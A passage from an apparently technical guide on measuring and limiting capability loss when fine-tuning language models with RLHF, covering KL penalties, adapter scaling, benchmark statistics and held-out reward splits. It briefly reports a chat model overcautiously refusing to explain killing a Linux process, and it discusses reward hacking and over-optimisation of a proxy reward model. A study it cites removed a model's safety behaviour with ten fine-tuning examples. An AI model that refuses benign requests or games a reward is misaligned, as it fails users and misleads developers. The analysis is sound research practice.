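The developer only has to multiply the finished adapter by c. At c = 0.5, an adapter with a scale of 2 runs at a scale of 1. Trying ten values of c takes ten evaluations and no further training. This works if reinforcement learning started from the frozen weights. If it started from a supervised adapter, the developer has to merge that adapter into the frozen weights first. Lin and colleagues tested LoRA and averaging as separate remedies, so a developer should check that the combination does equally well.

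They also tried mixing pretraining text into RLHF training, as InstructGPT's developers had. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, mixing did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the sample of pretraining text was too small. It contained about 400 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining, so some skills may hardly have appeared in it.

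In PPO runs with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger penalty recovered some of the lost capability, but averaging preserved much more at a similar reward.

The reward in these comparisons is mostly a reward model's score. If part of that score came from reward hacking, losing that part to a remedy does no harm. A developer choosing c should therefore compare benchmark scores with human judgements of the replies as well as with the proxy reward.

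The best value of c may also differ between layers. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They think this happened because early layers compute features that many tasks share, and averaging combines useful features from both models. They then chose a separate c for each third of the network, which improved the trade-off further. Using nine groups instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra settings let the averaged model overfit the reward.

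### How training changes skills it never uses

Training on support questions can change a model's algebra because both kinds of prompt pass through the same weights. Suppose a layer receives a vector x for a support question, and training needs to move the layer's output in the direction g. The simplest update adds η·g·xᵀ to the weight matrix, where η is the learning rate. For an algebra question with vector z, the output then moves by

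η · g · (x · z).

The algebra output stays the same only if the two questions' vectors, x and z, are perpendicular. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, the algebra output changes by 60% of the amount intended for the support output.

An adapter changes the layer's output for z by (α/r)·B·(Az), so it has no effect when Az is zero. But no part of the usual objective trains A to make Az zero on algebra problems. A low rank limits the adapter to a few directions, but these may include ones the model uses for algebra.

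Some of these side effects are harmless, and a few may help, as the early gains in common sense suggest. But the reward depends only on the support replies, so later updates correct damage to those replies and leave damage to other skills, such as algebra, in place.

The KL penalty also misses changes on other kinds of prompts, because it averages only over the training prompts. Imagine two adapters that earn the same reward and diverge from the reference by 0.05 nats per token on the support questions used for training. On algebra, one diverges by 0.001 nats per token and the other by 0.2. The objective gives both adapters the same value at every β. Raising β still tends to help, but only indirectly, because a policy that changes less on support questions usually changes less elsewhere.

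InstructGPT's extra term covers part of the blind spot. If D is the distribution of pretraining text, then

E_D[ log π(x) ] = −H(D) − KL( D ‖ π ),

where H(D) is the entropy of the text, which training can't change. Raising the policy's average log-probability on pretraining text is therefore the same as lowering its divergence from that text. The term acts as a second KL penalty, on text outside the RLHF prompts, with the data itself taking the place of the reference model. It protects a skill only as far as the sampled text exercises it, which fits the patchy results that Lin and colleagues got from replaying pretraining data.

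### KL on the new task as a predictor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the KL measured on the training prompts is a good guide to the loss of general capability. This is surprising if the damage happens on prompts that training never samples.

"RL's Razor" (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. The paper tested dozens of configurations on six unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following, then compared each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and benchmark performance. GRPO improved the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but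 lost much more on the benchmarks, especially after training on mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs than they could afford with language models, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it on pictures of digits and of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, where any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. Because many different labellings were fully correct, two runs could reach the same accuracy with very different outputs. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained (R²):

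| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference ‖ policy), which reverses the order of the two models in the usual RLHF penalty. It averages over the reference model's outputs, so it is large when the policy has become unlikely to produce what the reference would have produced. The usual order, KL(policy ‖ reference), did nearly as well. The size of the weight changes was a much worse predictor, since some large changes caused no forgetting and some small ones caused a lot. This is another reason not to infer capability loss from an adapter's norm.

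In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation, which leaves a typical prediction error of √(1 − 0.71), or 54%, of the original spread. If benchmark losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, predictions from KL will typically be off by about 2 points. The fit also seems to combine supervised runs, which forgot a lot, with GRPO runs, which forgot little, so KL might explain much less of the variation among GRPO runs alone.

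Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL on the new task goes with more damage elsewhere. One simple possibility is that both reflect how much the network's computation has changed overall. KL on the training prompts would then be a rough, indirect sign of damage.

### Training on the model's own responses

GRPO reached the same accuracy on the new task with less drift than supervised fine-tuning. This could be because GRPO trains on responses the policy has just written (on-policy data), or because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations separately on the chemistry task and found that the source of the responses mattered, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers caused about as little drift and forgetting as GRPO. A method that used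 both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

Howard Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They credit on-policy data for the reduced forgetting and find that a KL penalty contributes little, according to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

A small example shows why the source matters. Suppose a model gives three possible answers to a question: A, which is wrong, with probability 0.5; B, which is right, with probability 0.4; and C, which is also right, with probability 0.1. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the proportions of the others, B rises to 0.8 and C to 0.2. The divergence from the original model is

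0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

No other policy that is always right has a smaller divergence. Supervised training on a dataset where every example happens to use answer C would also produce a model that is always right, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version. Under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref), even without a KL penalty. They acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions exactly.

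Two results suggest that forgetting depends more on how far the model drifts from its starting point than on the training algorithm. In the image experiment, supervised training on correct labels calculated to move the model least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

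### What changes with a learned reward model

The theorem assumes that all correct answers earn the same reward, but a learned reward model almost never scores two answers equally. Suppose it gives A a score of 0, B a score of 1.0 and C a score of 1.1. Without a penalty, the policy will always answer C after enough training. Its divergence is then 2.30 nats, the same as if it had trained on the supervised dataset. The 0.1 difference between B and C may just be noise in the reward model.

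GRPO's normalisation keeps updates large even when reward differences are this small. On-policy training still moves the policy away from the reference gradually, so a short run may stay close to it. But unlike a run with a correctness reward, this one has no natural stopping point near the reference.

Lin and colleagues' results fit this account. Their rejection sampling closely resembles training on the policy's own correct answers, except that a reward model picks one winner every time, even if all the candidates are equally good. They saw steady losses in translation and reading comprehension, while Shenfeld and colleagues saw almost none on their benchmarks. The models, training tasks and tests all differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting comes from training with correctness rewards, so it isn't a safe assumption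 for a company running RLHF on support questions.

Reward hacking can make the loss of general capability worse. After gold reward peaks, further drift no longer improves the replies, but each update can still damage other skills.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets

Luo and colleagues found considerable forgetting even with rewards from fixed rules. They argue that earlier studies underestimated it by using narrow training tasks and old benchmarks, which may have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle images and text, on five recent tasks in turn: medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They updated all the weights instead of using adapters.

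They recorded the accuracy on each task straight after training on it, and again after the fifth task. The table averages these over the five tasks, in per cent, and the last column is the difference:

| Model size | Method | Straight after | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Supervised | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| 4 billion | GRPO, no penalty | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| 4 billion | GRPO, β = 0.04 | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
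| 2 billion | Supervised | 57.53 | 35.33 | 22.20 |
| 2 billion | GRPO, no penalty | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| 2 billion | GRPO, β = 0.04 | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |

Scores on single tasks could fall much more. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 21% on navigation before any training, reached 46% with GRPO and no penalty, and then fell to 11% after training on geometry.

The same model's older abilities declined too. Its average score across eleven general tests of visual understanding fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO and to 44.9 after supervised fine-tuning. Changes varied widely between tests. The score on one visual mathematics test rose from 56.9 to 65.1, while the score on a test using real-world photographs fell from 68.2 to 47.6.

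Both studies found that reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, though their titles suggest more disagreement. In the table above, it lost about half as much. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one task at a time and compared the best trade-offs from many settings, so their results are close to the best that reinforcement learning can do. Luo and colleagues trained on five tasks in a row with largely fixed settings, so their results are probably closer to what happens when nobody tunes a run to prevent forgetting. They also tested recently learned skills, which may be easier to lose than those from pretraining.

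Luo and colleagues seem to disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about KL partly because one group discusses the KL penalty and the other discusses the measured KL. Luo and colleagues write that the earlier study by Shenfeld and colleagues credits the penalty for some of reinforcement learning's advantage. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without a penalty, and their claim is about the measured KL. A penalty can fail to prevent forgetting even if the measured KL predicts forgetting well.

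Luo and colleagues also conclude that GRPO's penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. Their results for the larger model look more favorable to the penalty, which lowered accuracy straight after training by only 0.7 points and reduced the later loss of accuracy by 4.4 points. Their criticism is fairer for the smaller model, where the penalty reduced the later loss by 5.1 points but lowered accuracy straight after training by 7.1 points. That model may have forgotten less because it had learned less. These comparisons use a single value of β and have no error bars.

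The disagreement is about which prompts to use when measuring KL. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the current task indicates forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar enough. A good test would measure KL on both old-task and new-task prompts in the same runs and compare how well each predicts forgetting, but neither study does this. Luo and colleagues did measure KL on earlier tasks, and found it much lower for their own method than for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that led to more forgetting.

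Both claims could be right. Among runs on the same task, more drift may reliably bring more capability loss, while the loss per nat of KL differs between tasks and skills. A developer could then use the KL on support questions to compare similar support runs, but couldn't use a safe limit from someone else's mathematics run.

Luo and colleagues propose penalising changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This cut the loss to 2.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. But the method can't protect any weights during the first task, because there is no earlier movement to measure. It would not help a company that does a single RLHF run on a downloaded model, unless the company can also get a checkpoint from an earlier stage of that model's training.

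### How much a KL bound guarantees

Luo and colleagues support their argument with a bound on the loss. If the old policy becomes the new one, its average reward on an earlier task changes by at most

B · √( H · KL / 2 ).

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the number of tokens in a response. KL is the average divergence per token, with the old policy as the first argument, measured on the old policy's responses to prompts from the earlier task.

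The proof takes three steps. The average reward changes by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL between whole responses. The KL between whole responses is H times the average KL per token.

The guarantee is weak at realistic values. On a test scored right or wrong, B is 1. If answers are 200 tokens long and the divergence is only 0.001 nats per token, the bound is √(200 × 0.001 / 2) = 0.32, which would allow accuracy to fall from 80% to 48%. Guaranteeing a fall of no more than 2 points would require a divergence of no more than 0.000004 nats per token.

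Losses this large can occur at such a small KL. Suppose the answer to an algebra question depends on one digit. The old policy gets the digit right with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.5, and the other 199 tokens are unchanged. The divergence at that digit is 0.368 nats, as in the earlier "Yes" and "No" example. The average over all 200 tokens is only 0.0018 nats, which would look negligible in a log, but accuracy has fallen by 40 points, close to the bound of 43.

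The bound also can't predict how large a loss will be. A policy that explains its working in different words may have a large KL and still get every answer right. The bound applies only when KL is measured on prompts from the task the developer wants to protect, so a low KL on support questions doesn't guarantee a small loss on algebra.

### Measuring KL on unrelated prompts

To measure this drift, a developer can again compare the model with the adapter on and off, but on answers that the reference model wrote. Before the run, the reference model answers a few hundred prompts for each skill that matters, such as algebra, coding and translation, and the developer saves the answers. At each checkpoint, the average over the saved tokens of

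log π_ref(token) − log π(token)

estimates KL(π_ref ‖ π) per token on those prompts. It is unbiased because the reference model wrote the answers, provided that it sampled them from its full distribution. This is the order that predicted forgetting best in the image experiment and the one in the bound. It also saves computing time, since the policy doesn't have to write anything new.

The prompts don't need correct answers, so the developer can include skills that have no benchmark. It helps to report each skill separately and to look at the largest token differences as well as the average, which might reveal a case like the single wrong digit.

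The developer could also add this KL to the training objective, which would penalise drift on algebra directly. The reference model's saved answers would then serve the same purpose as InstructGPT's pretraining text, which suits developers who have a model's weights but not its original data. Each update would need some extra computation, and the policy might learn to stay close to the reference only on the prompts used in training. The developer should therefore also measure the KL on a second set of prompts kept out of training.

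## Broad benchmarks as monitors

A high KL on algebra prompts shows that the policy's algebra answers have changed, but not that they have got worse. To check that, the developer needs questions that can be marked, and public benchmarks supply thousands of them. If a benchmark score falls, the model may have lost an ability, it may have kept the ability but now present its answers differently, or the fall may be due to chance.

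### Choosing the tests

The benchmarks should cover skills that the training prompts don't exercise. If the support company tests its model on polite e-mails, gains from the training will offset any losses. It should test several unrelated skills, because each kind of test has gaps:

| Skill | Example | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU: multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Worse writing and explanations |
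| Mathematics | MATH: competition problems | Faulty working that reaches the right answer |
| Code | HumanEval: 164 short Python problems | Trouble with larger programs |
| Instruction following | IFEval: instructions a program can check, such as a word limit | False or useless content |
| Factuality | TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions | Unhelpful caution, since declining to answer avoids errors |
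| Long-form answers | Biographies or essays, marked by judges | Padding, if the judges like long replies |

The six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used include no competition mathematics or long-form answers.

The developer should report each skill separately, because gains in one can hide losses in another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared nearly 30 trained models with their starting checkpoints on 12 public benchmarks. The training included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Base models trained to reason step by step mostly improved a lot at mathematics and logic and forgot little overall, but they forgot a moderate amount of general knowledge and a large amount about culture.

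Many popular benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart. They give HumanEval as an example of quick saturation. The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice in their formula, which treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 90% on 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%, their index is 0.94 out of 1, which they class as very high saturation. Counting all 1,000 questions would give 0.13, which they class as low.

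For monitoring a run, the starting model's own score matters more than the best models' scores. Suppose training cuts the odds of a right answer by 40% on every question. A model that started at 60% on each question falls to 47%, but a model that started at 98% falls only to 97%. The same damage looks like noise on the easier test. Very hard tests have the opposite problem. A model that scores 30% on four-option questions probably knows only about 7% of the answers and guesses the rest, so it can lose at most 7 points of real knowledge.

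Contamination can also hide a loss of capability, because a model that saw the test questions in pretraining may still recall the answers after it has become worse at solving new problems. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answer keys. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. OpenAI found that some of its checks reject correct solutions and that its scores increasingly reflect exposure to the source code during training. Keeping test questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

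A simple precaution is to rewrite some questions with new names and numbers. If the score holds steady on the originals but falls on the rewritten versions, the model was probably remembering the answers. A rising score may not mean the model has improved either, since scores on some benchmarks have risen even when the rewards carried no information.

### Scoring by likelihood and scoring written answers

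A program can score a multiple-choice question without the model writing anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method. For a question x with possible answers a₁ to aₖ, the program calculates log P(aᵢ | x), the log-probability the model assigns to each answer, and treats the answer with the highest value as the model's choice. Alternatively, the model can write a reply, and a program extracts the answer from it.

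RLHF can lower either score without changing the other. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the starting model gives A a probability of 0.5 as its first token and B 0.3. After RLHF, the policy nearly always opens with a sentence about the question, which leaves the four letters a total probability of 0.02. If B now gets 0.009 and A gets 0.007, likelihood scoring marks the policy wrong, though its written reply may still work through the options and conclude that the answer is A.

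The reverse happens when the policy still ranks A first but its reply reaches the token limit before giving an answer. Likelihood scoring also can't detect refusals, because it compares only the listed answers. A model that has become worse at long calculations may keep its likelihood score too, since choosing among four numbers can be easier than working one out.

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that likelihood scoring suited earlier base models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. It suits instruction-tuned models less well. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these models' first-token probabilities often favor a different answer from the one they write, especially on sensitive questions that they may refuse. First-token scores also depended more on prompt format than written answers did.

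Likelihood scoring has a statistical advantage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score when a test needs no written reasoning, because this removes the randomness of sampling. In his example, it cuts the variance by two-thirds. But a precise score is of little use if it measures something other than what users see, so for a chat model the developer should rely mainly on written answers and use likelihood as a second measurement. If the written score falls and the likelihood score doesn't, the developer should examine the replies.

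### Deciding whether a fall is real

Suppose the starting model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the policy gets 570. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.57 × 0.43/1,000) = 0.022,

or 2.2 points. The fall of 3 points is then only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

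The results aren't independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses the change on each question. Say the policy lost 50 questions that the starting model got right and gained 20 that it got wrong. The changes are −1 for 50 questions, +1 for 20 and 0 for the other 930. Their standard error is

√( (70/1,000 − 0.03²) / 1,000 ) = 0.0083,

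or 0.83 points. The same fall is now 3.6 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 4.6 points.

The number of standard errors is approximately (lost − gained)/√(lost + gained), which gives 30/√70 = 3.6. If the policy had lost 200 questions and gained 170, the fall would still be 3 points but only 1.6 standard errors. The developer therefore has to save the result for every question, not just the two scores.

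Harmon and colleagues also correct the counts of lost and gained questions for lucky guesses. With four options per question, their formula gives an expected loss of 1,000 × (0.40/3) × 0.43 = 57 questions by chance. The policy actually lost only 50, so the corrected figure for forgetting would be zero, despite a clear fall in the score. The formula treats the two models' guesses as independent, but a policy and its starting checkpoint will often make the same guess. The net fall doesn't need this correction because, under the formula, guessing adds equally to the losses and the gains.

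Related questions make the standard error larger. MGSM, for example, translates each of its mathematics problems into several languages, so its 2,500 questions contain only 250 problems. Miller found that the correct standard error on MGSM was almost twice the one calculated by treating every question as independent. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it was three times as large. If grouping doubled the standard error in the worked example, the fall would be 1.8 standard errors instead of 3.6.

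Sampling adds more noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Its rule of thumb for tests with one sampled answer per question is that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of a single model's score. At a score of 60%, this corresponds to about 240 changed answers in 1,000, compared with 70 in the worked example. A net loss of 30 answers would then be only 1.9 standard errors.

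The remedy is to sample several answers to each question and average their scores before comparing the models. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The extra answers don't count as extra questions, however, and can't make 198 questions represent a whole subject. In another example, with continuous scores and no sampling noise, he calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

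Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can even make the score depend more on which questions were chosen. The developer should test both models at the temperature users will get.

Consecutive checkpoints can also supply the repeated answers. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per problem, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. The average covers several checkpoints, so it can't show that one particular checkpoint is better.

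A smooth benchmark curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang points out that every point on the curve uses the same questions, so its fluctuations reflect noise from sampling and training but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Checking many results raises the risk of a false alarm. If training changed nothing, a 5% significance test on 12 benchmarks at 20 checkpoints would still flag about 12 of the 240 comparisons, roughly half of them as falls. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 12 benchmarks at one checkpoint, this sets the threshold at about 2.9 standard errors, and the fall of 3.6 exceeds it. For all 240 comparisons the threshold is 3.7, just above the same fall. The correction is too strict here because neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores, but a developer who picked out the worst of 240 results should still repeat that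 benchmark on new questions before acting on the result.

None of these standard errors includes the variation between training runs. They can show that this checkpoint got worse, but another run with the same settings and a different random seed might not get worse. Suppose three seeds give falls of 3, 1 and 5 points. The average fall is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.2, but this is not significant with only three runs (p ≈ 0.12). How much the seed matters depends on the benchmark. Wang found that pairs of runs differing only in their seed produced more significant differences than chance would on one question-answering benchmark, but fewer on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

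### Telling lost ability from lost format

Reading the replies to all 50 lost questions takes perhaps an hour and also shows what went wrong. Some replies may contain the right answer in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and that others replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option. They warn that the forgetting measured in such models depends heavily on how the program extracts answers.

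To check for this, the developer can rescore both models' replies with a more lenient parser, which might accept "the second option" or "12 km" as well as "B". The parser mustn't accept a reply just because it mentions the right letter, since a long reply that discusses all four options would always pass. It's best to set the parser's rules before looking at the scores.

If RLHF doubles the typical length of a worked solution, a token limit that was high enough for the starting model may cut off many of the policy's answers. The developer should record how many replies reach the limit and rerun those questions with a higher one. In the worked example, suppose the policy's answers to 32 of the 50 lost questions are marked correct once the parser is more lenient and the limit is higher. If the starting model's results don't change, the policy has lost 18 questions and gained 20, so it no longer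 scores below the starting model.

Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. Lambert gives a 2023 example of a Llama 2 chat model refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Such refusals would lower the model's score on a programming test even if it had lost no knowledge of Linux. Lambert attributes them mainly to the developers' data and guidelines rather than to RLHF as a method, and says they have become less common.

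A mismatched chat template can make scores fall suddenly on every test at once. The template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. If the evaluation program uses a different template from the one used in training, the policy may continue the user's message or never stop writing. Printing the exact text sent to each model usually reveals the mistake.

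If the replies are complete and still wrong, the developer can add a few worked examples to the prompt to show the model what kind of answer the test requires. Harmon and colleagues found that such examples partly restored the performance of code models that had become worse at following instructions. The starting model needs the same examples as the policy, because it may improve too. If the starting model scores 60% and the policy 50% without examples, but they score 63% and 62% with them, most of the 10-point gap came from how the policy responded to the plain prompt. The gap still matters to customers, who don't put worked examples in their questions.

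### Spurious forgetting

A little training can also restore an ability that no prompt the developer tried could bring out. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, and trained the model on invented facts so that they knew exactly what it had learned.

Their dataset describes 200,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

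To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the training, briefly retrained each one on questions about half of the original fictional people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining couldn't teach the model the tested answers, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's. After retraining, accuracy was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final one, so only about 4 points of the apparent loss were lasting. The rest was a loss of what they call task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to the task.

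A similar effect appeared in an existing chat model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten examples that taught it a new, obedient identity cut its score on a safety test from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals of harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%.

A developer can run the same check on a falling benchmark by retraining a copy of the policy on a few similar questions that aren't in the test. Retraining a copy of an adapter takes little compute and leaves the original unchanged. The result is harder to interpret for algebra than for invented birthdays, because practice on some algebra problems can teach a model to solve others. The developer should therefore use few examples and give the starting model the same retraining. If the policy matches the retrained starting model almost at once, the ability was probably still there. If a gap remains, at least some of the loss is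 probably real, although longer retraining might have closed the gap.

A benchmark result can depend on when in the run it is measured. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of facts and then only on new ones. When the new answers resembled those in just one of the old sets, recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on it, and later declined slowly. When the new answers resembled those in both sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start.

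Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that moves the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The differences between the facts survive, so the model can recall them again once the shift reverses. Later training does lasting damage by changing the representations of individual facts. In an existing language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. Without this intervention, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, so a developer shouldn't expect more training alone to repair a loss. The retraining check is worth repeating at a later checkpoint, because a loss that was reversible at step 150 may be permanent by step 5,000.

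### When to evaluate, and against which model

The accuracy of Zheng and colleagues' model collapsed within 150 steps, and most of Liu and colleagues' failed GRPO runs had probably collapsed by step 50. Testing only every 1,000 steps would miss the start of such an early collapse. It is better to test the model before training and at steps 25, 50, 100, 200 and so on, with extra tests late in a long run. Most of these tests need only a few hundred fixed questions, along with the average reply length and the shares of unparsed, truncated and refused answers. The full set can be saved for a few checkpoints chosen in advance.

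Adapter checkpoints are small. One with 8.4 million parameters takes about 17 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the developer can keep dozens and later test the ones saved around a sudden fall in benchmark scores.

The baseline has to be the exact model that reinforcement learning started from, including any supervised adapter, at the same numerical precision. The baseline and the trained model also need the same prompts, template, token limit, temperature and scoring program. A published score for the downloaded model is a poor substitute. Akhtar and colleagues found that different leaderboards for the same benchmark often use different evaluation set-ups, so a 3-point fall from a published score may come entirely from the set-up. It also helps to run the starting model twice, because the questions whose results change between runs show how many losses and gains come from sampling alone.

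A benchmark stops being an independent test once the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and chance makes their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring one will score about 1.9 points above its true level on average. If all 20 are 3 points worse than the starting model, the chosen one will appear only about 1 point worse. Using the benchmark to choose β, the learning rate or the adapter rank has the same effect.

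The developer can avoid this by splitting each benchmark before the run, choosing the checkpoint on one part and reporting the score on the other. Questions about the same passage, or translations of the same problem, should stay in the same part. Each part has fewer questions, so its standard error is larger. If 1,000 questions are split in half, the paired standard error in the worked example rises from 0.83 points to about 1.2, and a 3-point fall is 2.6 standard errors instead of 3.6.

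## Tests that separate the causes

A confirmed fall on broad benchmarks shows that the model has lost capability, but not whether the rise in reward reflects better replies. To find out, the developer needs to score each checkpoint on prompts kept out of training, using both the proxy reward and the gold reward. Comparing these scores with the training reward shows how much of the apparent gain depends on the training prompts and how much on errors in the reward model.

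### Splitting the apparent gain

Let P_train and P_new be the rise in proxy reward since the start of the run, on the training prompts and on held-out prompts. Let G_new be the rise in gold reward on the held-out prompts. Then

P_train − G_new = (P_train − P_new) + (P_new − G_new).

The left side is how much the training curve overstates the improvement that customers will see. The first bracket is the prompt gap, which grows with prompt overfitting. The second is the proxy–gold gap, which grows when the reward model overrates the policy's new replies. The equation always holds because P_new cancels. None of these scores covers unrelated tasks, so capability loss has to be measured separately with the benchmarks.

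To put the changes in a common unit before subtracting, the developer can divide each one by the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores, using one value for both proxy terms and another for gold. It is best to use the standard deviation among replies to the same prompt. Reward models are trained on comparisons within a prompt, so score differences between prompts may mean nothing. If that standard deviation is 0.8 and the average score rises by 1.36, the change is +1.7 standard deviations.

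This makes the proxy and gold scales only roughly comparable. In Gao and colleagues' simple model with normally distributed errors, a proxy gain of p standard deviations brings an expected gold gain of ρp, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. If ρ is 0.7, a proxy gain of 1.7 brings an expected gold gain of about 1.2, leaving a gap of 0.5 even though the replies are still improving. Disagreement between human raters lowers ρ and widens the gap. A moderate gap is therefore normal, and the clearest sign of over-optimisation is gold reward falling from one checkpoint to the next while proxy reward rises.

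Small gaps may also be noise. If each model gives one reply to each of 300 prompts, the standard error of each change is at least √(2/300), or about 0.08, and that of the prompt gap is about 0.12.

### Four invented runs

The numbers in this table are made up to show how the split works. All except the benchmarks are in standard deviations of the starting policy.

| Run | Training proxy | Held-out proxy | Held-out gold | Benchmarks | Prompt gap | Proxy–gold gap |
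|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.8 | +1.7 | −0.2 | Flat | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 | Flat | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| C | +1.2 | +1.15 | +1.0 | −6 points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| D | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 | Flat | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Run A is a case of reward over-optimisation, so more training prompts wouldn't help. Nearly all of the proxy gain carries over to new prompts, which means the policy has learned something general, but people like the new replies slightly less than the old ones.

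Run B shows prompt overfitting, because two-thirds of its proxy gain disappears on new prompts. The remaining third is real improvement. Gold ratings of replies to the training prompts would reveal more about the cause. If those ratings rose by 1.7, the policy learned good answers to particular questions, and a wider range of questions should help. If they rose by only 0.5, the policy learned the reward model's mistakes on those questions, and a better reward model or fewer passes may also help.

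The support replies in run C really did improve, and both gaps are within the noise. The fault is capability loss, so replacing the reward model would probably waste money.

Run D has two faults. Its training curve overstates the improvement by 2.0, the same as in run A, but 0.8 of that comes from the prompts and 1.2 from the reward model. The developer should fix the reward model before adding prompts. If the developer only adds prompts, the policy may learn exploits that work on every prompt, in which case the held-out proxy reward will rise while the replies get worse.

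### Tests on saved checkpoints

Scoring replies to held-out prompts is a natural first test because it requires only some sampling. A small gap between scores on training and held-out prompts is reassuring only about new prompts that resemble the training ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions scored almost as well as models trained directly on its test questions. By that measure they had hardly overfitted, yet such methods still did poorly when the distribution or difficulty of the questions changed. The study used benchmarks rather than RLHF prompts, but a random split of support questions has the same weakness.

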